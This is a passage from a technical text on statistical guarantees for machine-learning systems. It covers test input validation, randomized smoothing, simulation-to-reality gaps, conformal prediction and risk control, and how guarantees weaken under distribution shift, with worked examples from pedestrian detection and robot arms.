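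*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power grids. The company wanted to add Canadian snow to photographs from South Korea, but some of the results had snow so thick that even an expert couldn't have found a fault. To filter out such images, Ghobari and colleagues trained a program to combine 13 measures of image similarity and to ask a person whenever it was unsure. It judged 97% of the images correctly, and about 3.3% of those it accepted were invalid. If a fault detector failed on all the invalid images and on no others, it would appear to fail on about 330 of every 10,000 accepted images. The filter is therefore useful for finding a detector's failures but far too inaccurate for showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

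Like other adaptive searches, this one doesn't give a failure rate, even if every image is valid. A tester could instead draw images from the generative model at random, but the resulting rate would apply to the mix of images that model produces. Maryam and colleagues trained most of their generative models on the same images as the classifier, so a situation missing from those images would probably be missing from the test as well.

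### Human vision as the standard

Designers of corruption benchmarks choose how strong the corruptions are. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead base the limit on corruption strength on human performance: if people can still recognize an object after a change to the image, a machine should too.

Each change to an image gets a score from 0 to 1. A change that people can't see, or that improves the image, scores 0. Otherwise the score is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For artificial frost, people's accuracy didn't drop significantly until the score passed 0.84. To meet the requirement, a classifier must therefore be at least as accurate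 on images with frost scores up to 0.84 as on the originals.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For example, random noise within the human limit lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.53% to 99.08%, nearly doubling the number of errors. This drop of 0.45 percentage points has a standard error of 0.61. The network fails the test because the drop could be as large as 1.45 points, but the data are also compatible with no drop, so the failure does not show that ResNet50 violates the requirement.

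The human limit gives engineers a basis for deciding where to set the edge of the operating envelope. But the requirement is relative, so a classifier that mislabels 10% of the original images passes if it also mislabels 10% of the altered ones. It also averages over the permitted range, so good results in light frost can offset poor results in heavy frost. The limits also depend on the images. On a set of much smaller, blurrier pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61.

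### An envelope with a proof

*Randomized smoothing* provides a proven envelope around a single image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and reports the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy produces that answer. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

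R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the reported answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof works because changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by d. For any network, this shift can't lower the probability of the most common answer below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R. Nobody has to analyze the network itself, so the method works for networks of any size.

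Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25. The tester finds the most common answer in a small first batch of noisy copies, then runs 1,000 more, and all of them give that answer. The formula for tests without a failure then puts p at 0.9931 or higher with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so R is about 0.62.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.62, the certified radius, spread evenly over them would alter each value by 0.0016, or less than half of one gray level out of 255. A light fog that brightened every value by 0.1 would be a change of size 39, which is 63 times the radius. To certify the answer against that fog with 1,000 copies, the tester would need noise almost 16 times as large as the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognize anything through that much noise.

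Within its radius, the certificate is a worst-case guarantee that holds even against an opponent who chooses the change. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost, the method can certify "lamppost". It also gives no information about a new city, whose streets differ from every certified image in nearly all their pixels. Hu and colleagues avoided simple pixel distances because such distances don't reflect how much an image has changed to a human viewer.

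### From simulated to real performance

Veeravasarapu and colleagues (2015) measured gaps between simulated and real tests, although for vision methods older than neural networks. In one test, they checked an assumption used in many surveillance programs, that a change in lighting doesn't alter which pixels in a small patch are brighter than others. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the brightness order stays the same and near 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one.

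| Condition or part of the scene | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, daylight | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Whole scene, fog | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Whole scene, night | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Edges | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Evenly colored areas | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Shadow boundaries | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The simulator ranked daylight, fog and night correctly and came close to the real values, but its values were far too high for some parts of the scene and far too low for others. If a program reported an intruder wherever the correlation fell below 0.5, these averages suggest it would raise false alarms at shadow boundaries in the simulator but on evenly colored areas in reality. An engineer who used the simulator to fix the false alarms would therefore work on shadow boundaries instead of evenly colored areas.

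Another test concerned a formula for how fog and haze change colors. The formula's average error was 0.14 degrees in simulated fog and 0.58 degrees in real fog, and the simulation also understated the error in three of the other four weather conditions. A likely reason is that the simulated weather followed simplified physics similar to the formula's own, a problem with simulations that Förstner had conceded in the 1990s. In a companion paper, *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (2015), the group suggests that safety-critical uses may require estimating the simulator's settings in detail from real data.

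Simulator graphics have improved a great deal since 2015, but simulators still need to be compared with reality. The most useful comparison pairs each simulated scene with a real one. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) uses synthetic versions of real street scenes to check whether a network fails in the same way on both. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreates generated scenes in reality and runs the tested system on both versions.

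Paired scenes also show how far a simulator can reduce the need for real tests. For any set of paired scenes,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of scenes that fail only in reality.

Suppose a tester pairs 1,000 randomly chosen real scenes with simulated copies and finds none where the component fails on the real scene but not on the copy. The 95% upper bound on the share of such scenes is about 0.3%. Even if the simulator then runs 10 million scenes without a failure, the bound on the real failure rate will still be about 0.3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real scenes, as many as the tester would need without a simulator. Using fewer requires a further assumption, such as that the simulator is as accurate in fog as in daylight. In the whole-scene results above, the gap between simulated and real values was nearly four times as large in fog.

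## What do conformal prediction and risk control guarantee?

Conformal prediction gives error bounds for a neural network without requiring a model of the noise, the environment or the network. The engineer needs only the network's outputs and a calibration set of labeled examples that are exchangeable with future ones. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, dates from 2002. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) implements it in a few lines of code.

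### A threshold from ranks

Suppose a network looks at roadside objects and gives each possible label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or lamppost, a confidence between 0 and 1. The engineer wants a *prediction set*, a list of labels that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the network is badly wrong, such as 1 minus its confidence in the correct label.
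2. Compute this score for each of the n calibration examples and sort the results.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new object, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration examples, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new object contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.2.

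To see why this works, imagine sorting the new object's score for its correct label in among the other 1,000. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks (leaving ties aside). The set omits the correct label only if the new score lands in one of the last 100 ranks. Therefore

P(correct label is in the set) = k/(n + 1) = 901/1,001 ≈ 90.01%.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or what the images look like, so it holds even for a terrible network. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the correct label 90% of the time, but only because they would contain about 90% of all labels. The guarantee covers only how often the sets contain the correct label, so their usefulness still depends on the network.

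### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, as well as over new objects. For the one set actually collected, the true coverage is fixed and may be above or below 90%. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100, which has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and it falls below 90% for almost half of all calibration sets.

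Raising the threshold slightly turns the guarantee about average coverage into one that holds with high probability. If the engineer uses the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, the true coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this stronger guarantee needs independent draws, while exchangeability is enough for the average one.

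The same procedure can limit a pedestrian detector's miss rate. The engineer calibrates on pedestrians only, and the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the score for that label is within the threshold. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, α is 0.0001, and the calibration set needs at least 9,999 pedestrians for k to be no larger than n. With fewer, no finite threshold satisfies the rule, so the detector would have to report every object as a pedestrian.

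With exactly 9,999 pedestrians in the calibration set, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one lamppost mislabeled as a pedestrian could determine it. There is also a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. Being 95% confident that it doesn't takes about 30,000 pedestrians, the same number a conventional test needs if it records no failures. Conformal prediction doesn't require a noise model, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to bound a rare failure.

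The bound also covers only one kind of error. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a filter for toxic online comments whose threshold is calibrated on harmless comments, so it flags at most 10% of harmless comments on average. It caught 70% of the toxic comments in their test, but the method doesn't guarantee that figure. Similarly, a guaranteed miss rate for pedestrians doesn't limit the number of false alarms.

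### Controlling other losses

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to errors that come in degrees. A program that marks tumors in medical images, for example, may miss part of a tumor, and its loss is the share of tumor pixels it missed. A setting λ controls how cautious the program is, and a higher λ makes it mark more pixels. The engineer chooses the lowest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

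where B is the largest possible loss. With 1,000 images, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%. This is again a promise about the average, and a program that missed every tenth tumor completely and marked the others perfectly would satisfy it.

The proof compares two choices of λ. Suppose the engineer knew the loss on the new image and chose λ so that the average loss over all n + 1 images was at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new image would also be at most α. In reality the engineer doesn't know the new loss and must assume the worst value, B, so the chosen λ is at least as high. If a higher λ never increases the loss, the bound holds for this λ too.

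The guarantee can fail without that last condition, a *monotone* loss. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 settings of an agent on 100 tasks. Each setting has a true failure rate of 20%, and failures at different settings are independent. With α = 0.1, the rule accepts a setting that fails on at most 9 of the 100 tasks. A single setting has only a 0.23% chance of doing this well by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 90%. The engineer would then deploy an agent that fails twice as often as permitted. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, for some losses that aren't monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

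One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The bound then holds, with formulas given in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), but one bad result at a very cautious setting raises the loss at every less cautious setting, so the engineer may find no acceptable setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one example hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting. A monotone loss is one way to get stability. Non-monotone losses matter for agents because changing a setting may change which actions they take. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts an agent's policy through such a setting and notes that the expected loss need not fall steadily as the setting changes.

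*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the requirement altogether by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis that the risk is above α. It calculates how likely results at least as good as those observed would be if the risk were exactly α, and accepts the setting only if this probability is very small. With N settings and a total error allowance of δ, the simplest version requires a probability of at most δ/N. In the agent example with δ = 0.1, that is 0.0001, so a setting passes only if the agent completes all 100 tasks. An agent that fails on 20% of tasks has practically no chance of passing, but even one that fails on 2% has a 13% chance. Engineers can rank the settings in advance from most to least promising, test each at the full δ and stop at the first that fails, which can reduce the number of good settings rejected.

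Learn then Test guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true risk is at most α. It works for almost any loss and for several at once, provided the calibration examples are independent draws. In the main example, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues controlled three properties of a program that outlines and names objects in photographs. With 90% confidence, the program finds and correctly names at least 50% of the objects, its outlines overlap the true ones by at least 50% on average, and its lists of possible names contain the right one at least 75% of the time. Controlling all three together is statistically impressive, but these levels are much weaker than a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

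In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The loss is the error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. This loss isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Learn then Test can still limit the error rate with high probability. In one experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used 5,000 labeled photographs to keep the error rate of an image classifier's answers below 15% with 90% confidence.

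### Why no method can cover every input

All these guarantees average over inputs. A car passenger might prefer 90% coverage for the particular scene ahead, whatever it contains. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

The proof adds a rare exception that the calibration data will almost certainly miss. Suppose that under some distribution no exact image has a positive probability of occurring, and let x be any image and y any label, however absurd. A second distribution is identical except that one input in a million is exactly x, with y as its correct label. Under the second distribution, a method with 90% coverage for every input must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 calibration examples from the second distribution have a 99.9% chance of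 containing no copy of x, and are then indistinguishable from examples from the first. The method must therefore include y in its set for x at least 89.9% of the time under the first distribution too.

As the exception becomes rarer, this figure approaches 90%. Since y could be any label, the set for x must contain each label at least 90% of the time. A method could do as well by ignoring the data and listing every label nine times out of ten and no labels the rest of the time. For numerical predictions, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the interval would have infinite average length. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a theorem on hypothesis tests that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam.

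An engineer can avoid the theorem's limit in two ways. If there are only a few distinct inputs and each recurs often, the engineer can calibrate for each one separately, but street images hardly ever repeat. The engineer can also assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which rules out the exception at x. Lei and Wasserman show that, under such assumptions, coverage for each input approaches the target as the data grow, but this doesn't guarantee the target for a calibration set of any particular size.

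### What coverage by group costs

The engineer can guarantee coverage for groups named in advance by running the procedure separately on each group's calibration examples. But limiting the average miss rate for wheelchair users to 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 examples of them. If 1 in 200 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, finding that many in random street scenes would mean labeling about 2 million pedestrians. Deliberately filming wheelchair users would be much cheaper, but the footage would have to represent the wheelchair users the car will meet.

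*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has named. If each group makes up at least a share s of the population, an overall error rate of α·s keeps the error rate in every group at or below α, even if all the errors fall in one group. To guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, a doctor would therefore need prediction intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. These intervals are usually much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

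For pedestrians, keeping the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 in every group as large as wheelchair users requires an overall miss rate of 1 in 2 million, and so about 2 million calibration pedestrians. That is as many as random sampling needed for wheelchair users alone. But the stricter threshold applies to everyone, so the detector would raise many more false alarms. Barber and colleagues also found an intermediate guarantee, which covers a limited family of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. This can work with moderately wide intervals if the family is simple enough for the amount of data.

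### Alarms for robots

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) used conformal thresholds to predict when a robot arm would fail. A neural network turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second, small network used the first one's internal activity to estimate the risk that the attempt would fail. The system raised an alarm when this estimate passed a threshold that varied during the attempt.

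They set the threshold using successful attempts, so α controls how often the alarm interrupts a robot that would have succeeded, but not how often it misses a failure. They also added attempts with clutter or reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, to make the data more like real use. They did not assume that these attempts were exchangeable with the original ones, so even the false alarm target has no formal guarantee in deployment.

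The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that the alarm caught. A perfect alarm scores 1. Each score is an average over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Robot network and setting | Alarm on every attempt | Earlier conformal method | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
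| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST outperformed the earlier method in all four cases and separated failures from successes better on a second measure. But for π₀ on the real robot, raising an alarm on every attempt scored 0.73, higher than either method. That score implies that about 58% of attempts failed, so a constant alarm was right more often than not, but it would have prevented the robot from completing any task.

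### Meeting the bound by abstaining

A selective predictor can satisfy its guarantee and be just as useless. For example, an agent might handle 70% of customer requests correctly, behind a gate that must keep the error rate below 5% on the requests it lets through. In a calibration set of 10,000 requests, the gate passes only 300 routine lookups, and the agent gets 6 of them wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.9%, so the gate meets its limit while sending 97% of requests to a person.

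How often a system must abstain depends on the quality of its model. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for the tool calls of a language model with 14 billion parameters. The gate could let every call through when 70% of executed calls had to be correct, but it had to block nearly all of them when the requirement rose to 90%. A gate for a stronger model, used to block online comments automatically, still handled most of its traffic at 90%.

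A gate may also have to stay closed because there are too few examples to prove that it is safe. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answered calibration examples give an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%, with 95% confidence that every certificate issued is correct:

| Groups certified separately | True error rate | Answered examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
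| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Certifying 50 groups instead of one multiplies the examples needed per group by only 2.5, although the total rises to 22,500. Even with that many, about 10 of the 50 groups would probably fail to get a certificate. The distance between the true error rate and the limit affects the required sample size far more than the number of groups does. At a true error rate of 9%, the 50 groups need about 670,000 examples in total, not counting abstentions.

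Merging groups makes guarantees easier to obtain, but it can hide the differences that separate guarantees were meant to reveal. Priye and colleagues tested merging on requests to conversational assistants. When they allowed merging only within a named scenario, the share of requests that the system could answer under a certificate was 17 to 25 percentage points lower than with unrestricted merging.

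The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next. A customer whose request goes to a person may wait an hour, while a car whose detector abstains at a crossing has to brake or rely on another sensor. If a fleet met 100,000 pedestrians a day at crossings and its detectors abstained in 1% of these encounters, its cars would have to do this 1,000 times a day.

A guarantee can also cover how often a system abstains. In another experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used Learn then Test to limit two rates at once for a program that sorts small pictures into ten classes. With 90% confidence, the program would reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures as unfamiliar, and its prediction sets for the rest would omit the correct class at most 1% of the time. If no setting passes both tests, the procedure returns none, and the engineer has to improve the network, collect more examples or accept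 weaker limits.

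## What happens to a guarantee when the inputs change?

Ordinary tests and conformal prediction both bound a failure rate for Q, the distribution that supplied the examples. On its own, that bound puts no limit on the failure rate under P, the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses everyone who stands against a low sun on a wet road, and nobody else. If 1 in 10,000 test pedestrians stands in such glare, the miss rate under Q is 0.0001. On a road that points toward the sunrise, half of the pedestrians on a wet winter morning may stand in glare, and the miss rate under P would then be 0.5.

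A bigger test on Q would only measure the 0.0001 more precisely. This is a pure covariate shift, because the detector and the correct answers are the same in both places. The failure rate under P can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how common glare is. To extend the bound to P, an engineer has to assume something about how far P can be from Q.

### What a limited shift allows

Let q be the failure rate under Q. In the formulas below, a situation x includes both the image and the correct answer, so the formulas also cover conditional shift.

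One assumption limits the *total variation distance* (TV). This is the largest difference, over all sets of situations, between a set's probability under P and its probability under Q. The situations in which the detector fails are one such set, so

failure rate under P ≤ q + TV.

If the tested failure rate q is 0.0001 and the distance between the test inputs and the new inputs is 0.01, the failure rate can reach 0.0101, about 100 times the tested rate. This happens if 1% of the traffic moves from harmless situations to ones where the system fails.

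An engineer could instead limit the *density ratio* P(x)/Q(x). If no situation is more than M times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate under P ≤ M · q,

which is 0.001 for M = 10. The *chi-squared divergence* is less strict, because it lets a few rare situations become much more common. It averages the squared change in frequency:

χ² = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

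failure rate under P ≤ q + √(χ² · q(1 − q)).

For χ² = 1 this is about 0.0101. In the worst case, failing situations become 101 times as common, and the frequency of everything else barely changes.

| Assumption | Largest rate in use if the tested rate is 0.0001 | Tested rate needed to keep the rate in use at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 0.0101 | None is low enough |
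| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 0.0101 | 0.00000001 |

A manageable amount of extra testing can compensate for a limited density ratio, since a bound of 0.00001 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The chi-squared assumption requires about 300 million such trials. Under the total variation assumption, no amount of testing is enough, because the added 0.01 remains even if the detector never fails in the test. The same addition matters little for a loose guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of at most ρ in total variation lowers conformal coverage by at most ρ, so prediction sets with 90% coverage would keep at least 89% under a shift of 0.01.

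Engineers need evidence for the limit they place on the shift. They can look for it by training a program to tell test images from road images. If the program is right 60% of the time on an equal mix, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.2. If it does no better than chance, the distributions may be close, or the program may have failed to detect the difference. July and January images are so easy to tell apart that the distance between their distributions is near 1, which makes the bound useless even for a detector that handles snow perfectly.

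Actual losses can therefore be much smaller than the bound permits. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a small language model for 88% coverage on grade-school math problems, then evaluated it on other tests, including graduate-level science questions. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. This is reassuring for those tests, but the minimum has to allow for the worst shift of the same size, and the next shift may be closer to that worst case.

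New conditions are a particular difficulty. Suppose 0.1% of the people at crossings ride a new kind of motorized skateboard that did not exist when the engineers collected the test images, and the detector misses half of them. The miss rate becomes

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006,

six times the tested rate. A fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day would miss 60 of them instead of 10. A random sample of 1,000 road images has a 37% chance of containing no such rider.

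The density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are both infinite here, because the new riders have probability zero under Q. The total variation distance is at most 0.001, so the rate can be at most 0.0011. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which is also finite and would give a limit of about 0.0017 for this mixture. The method treats the model as a black box, whereas many other certificates require the model's output to change smoothly with its input.

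### Changing the threshold to fit the shift

If the engineer knows how the input frequencies have changed, *weighted conformal prediction* can correct for the change. Each calibration example gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is the frequency of its input under the new distribution P divided by its frequency under the calibration distribution Q. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the examples at or below it carry 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the count. The total includes the new example's own weight, as if its score were infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that the resulting sets have the promised coverage under P. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that the proof requires the exact ratio and unchanged outcome probabilities for each input.

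Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration scenes were recorded at night, and the prediction sets omit the correct label in 6% of day scenes and 46% of night scenes, or 10% overall. If half of all scenes in use are at night, the sets will omit the correct label 26% of the time. Weighted calibration counts each night scene 5 times and each day scene 0.56 times. This produces a threshold that lets more labels into the sets, which brings the omission rate back to 10%. Weighting also makes the threshold estimate less precise, because the 1,000 weighted scenes are worth only about 360 unweighted ones. It can't correct for snow if no calibration scene contains any.

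Engineers usually have to estimate the weights. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, put a range around each weight and widen the prediction to cover every combination of weights in those ranges. An engineer who knows only that 40% to 60% of scenes will be at night would let the weight of a night scene vary from 4 to 6. In the paper's experiments, the predictions widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data.

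A *robust* method needs only a limit on the size of the shift. *Robust Validation* (2020) proves that, for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, calibrating at a stricter level guards against every permitted distribution. To keep 90% coverage under any shift with χ² up to 1, the engineer calibrates for about 99.2%. To keep a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 under the same limit, the engineer must calibrate for 1 in 100 million, which takes about 100 million calibration pedestrians. The engineer also has to choose the divergence and the limit, and *Robust Validation* describes choosing them well as a longstanding problem.

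*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a method for gradual change that gives recent calibration scores more weight than old ones. The method doesn't require knowing the form of the drift, but it needs a steady supply of recent labels and will lag behind a sudden change.

*Adaptive* conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the threshold after every prediction. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working value αₜ and updates it by

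αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last set omitted the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. Each error makes the next set more cautious. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the error rate over the first 10,000 predictions is certain to lie within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, whatever the inputs were. This is remarkable for a method that assumes nothing about P.

However, the method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, and it reacts to errors only after they happen. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so a good month can offset a bad week of fog. With the same step size and a target of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 2 million predictions with known answers for the guaranteed margin to shrink to the size of the target.

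### Estimating the error rate without new labels

Unlabeled images from a new environment can't alone determine a detector's error rate there. Suppose a simple detector calls every upright shape a pedestrian. In testing, half of all objects are pedestrians, and 90% of pedestrians and 30% of other objects look upright, so the detector misclassifies 20% of objects. In a new town, unlabeled images show that 84% of objects look upright, but not how many of those objects are pedestrians.

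One explanation is *label shift*, in which the frequency of each class changes but its appearance doesn't. Pedestrians would then make up 90% of objects, and the error rate would be 12%. Under covariate shift, an upright shape would still have a 75% chance of being a pedestrian, and the error rate would be 23%. The unlabeled images are the same in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

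Every estimate from unlabeled data relies on an assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. Some reweight the old test results, as weighted conformal prediction does. Others infer accuracy from the model's confidence, or from how often several models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains that these two signals can fail after a shift, because confidence may no longer track accuracy and models may agree more while they are consistently wrong.

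*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) gives a bound on a classifier's error rate on new data, under an explicit assumption. The tester searches for a simple "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the one being tested on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. If the classifier's old error rate is 1%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of old images and 6% of new ones, the bound on the new error rate is 1 + (6 − 1) = 6%, plus an allowance for sampling. The bound assumes that the classifier's error rate rises no more between the old and new data than its disagreement with the critic does. That is plausible when the network's internal features still suit the new images, but nobody can confirm it without labels for those images.

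In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the classifier's own predictions as substitute labels for recalibration. In experiments on small images, this recovered part of the lost coverage, with larger prediction sets. Their bound depends on the classifier's original error and on a limit on how much each class's appearance has changed.

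These estimates can reveal a large decline in performance, but they are far too coarse to measure rare failures. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) presents a method whose estimates mostly came within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, a margin 1,000 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Missing outcomes also bias the estimates. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulated hospitals that record outcomes only for selected patients, and an estimate that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the model's error at every shifted hospital.

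*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives conditions for when old data are enough for accurate classification in the new environment, when unlabeled new data are also needed, and when new labels are necessary. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a small labeled sample with many unlabeled inputs to estimate true and false positive rates. An engineer who trusts none of these methods' assumptions has to repeat the whole test with newly labeled examples.

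### Certificates under deliberate shifts

Priye and colleagues tested how changes in the requests affect the certificates for their gate, which answers a request only when its confidence is high enough. At least 90% of the answers had to be correct. The requests came from a dataset for conversational assistants, and some were out of scope, meaning that the assistant has no function for them. The researchers used five trained models, with 30 repetitions each. They created a label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, and a conditional shift by turning some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

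| Shift | Remedy | Correct answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | Recalibration on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% severity | Recalibration on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

Without a remedy, only 75.3% of answers were correct when 30% of requests were out of scope. Reweighting with exact ratios fixed this, but the gate then refused more than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, which are all an engineer would normally have, the gate answered more requests but missed the 90% requirement. Reweighting cannot help under the conditional shift, because each input is as frequent as before and so every weight is 1.

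A monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic was too slow to protect users. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are hard to detect in small samples. For example, 100 labeled answers contain about 5 errors at an error rate of 5% and 7 or 8 at 7.5%. Telling these rates apart reliably takes several hundred labels, and the gate keeps serving answers while the labels accumulate.

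Singh, Happi and colleagues (*BOKBO*, 2026) tested a conformal threshold on simulated robot arms. The robot generates several candidate actions by adding random noise to a proposed one, then picks the candidate that looks best. A small network estimates whether that action would press too hard on an object, and the robot abstains if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Without abstention, 8.6% of actions were unsafe, and the target was 5%. They repeatedly split their data into training, calibration and test sets and counted how often the unsafe rate in the test set met the target.

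| Test condition | Median unsafe rate | Divisions that met the target | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Difficulty setting doubled | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| New objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different family of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Stronger action noise | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues report that the bound held under four shifts, but one of these is the unshifted condition. Under the other three, the median unsafe-action rate stayed below 5%, but the rate exceeded 5% in about one in five divisions. The calibration rule also limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, whereas the paper's theorem is about their share of executed actions. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a limit of 5% of all decisions allows 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe.

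The bound failed when noise exceeded 0.20, the highest level covered by calibration. The median unsafe rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21 and 8.7% at 0.25. At 0.25 the robot also abstained less often than usual, so an operator who watched only the abstention rate would have thought it was performing better. Leaving tasks out of the network's training also raised the unsafe rate, with medians of 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4% on three objects it had not trained on.

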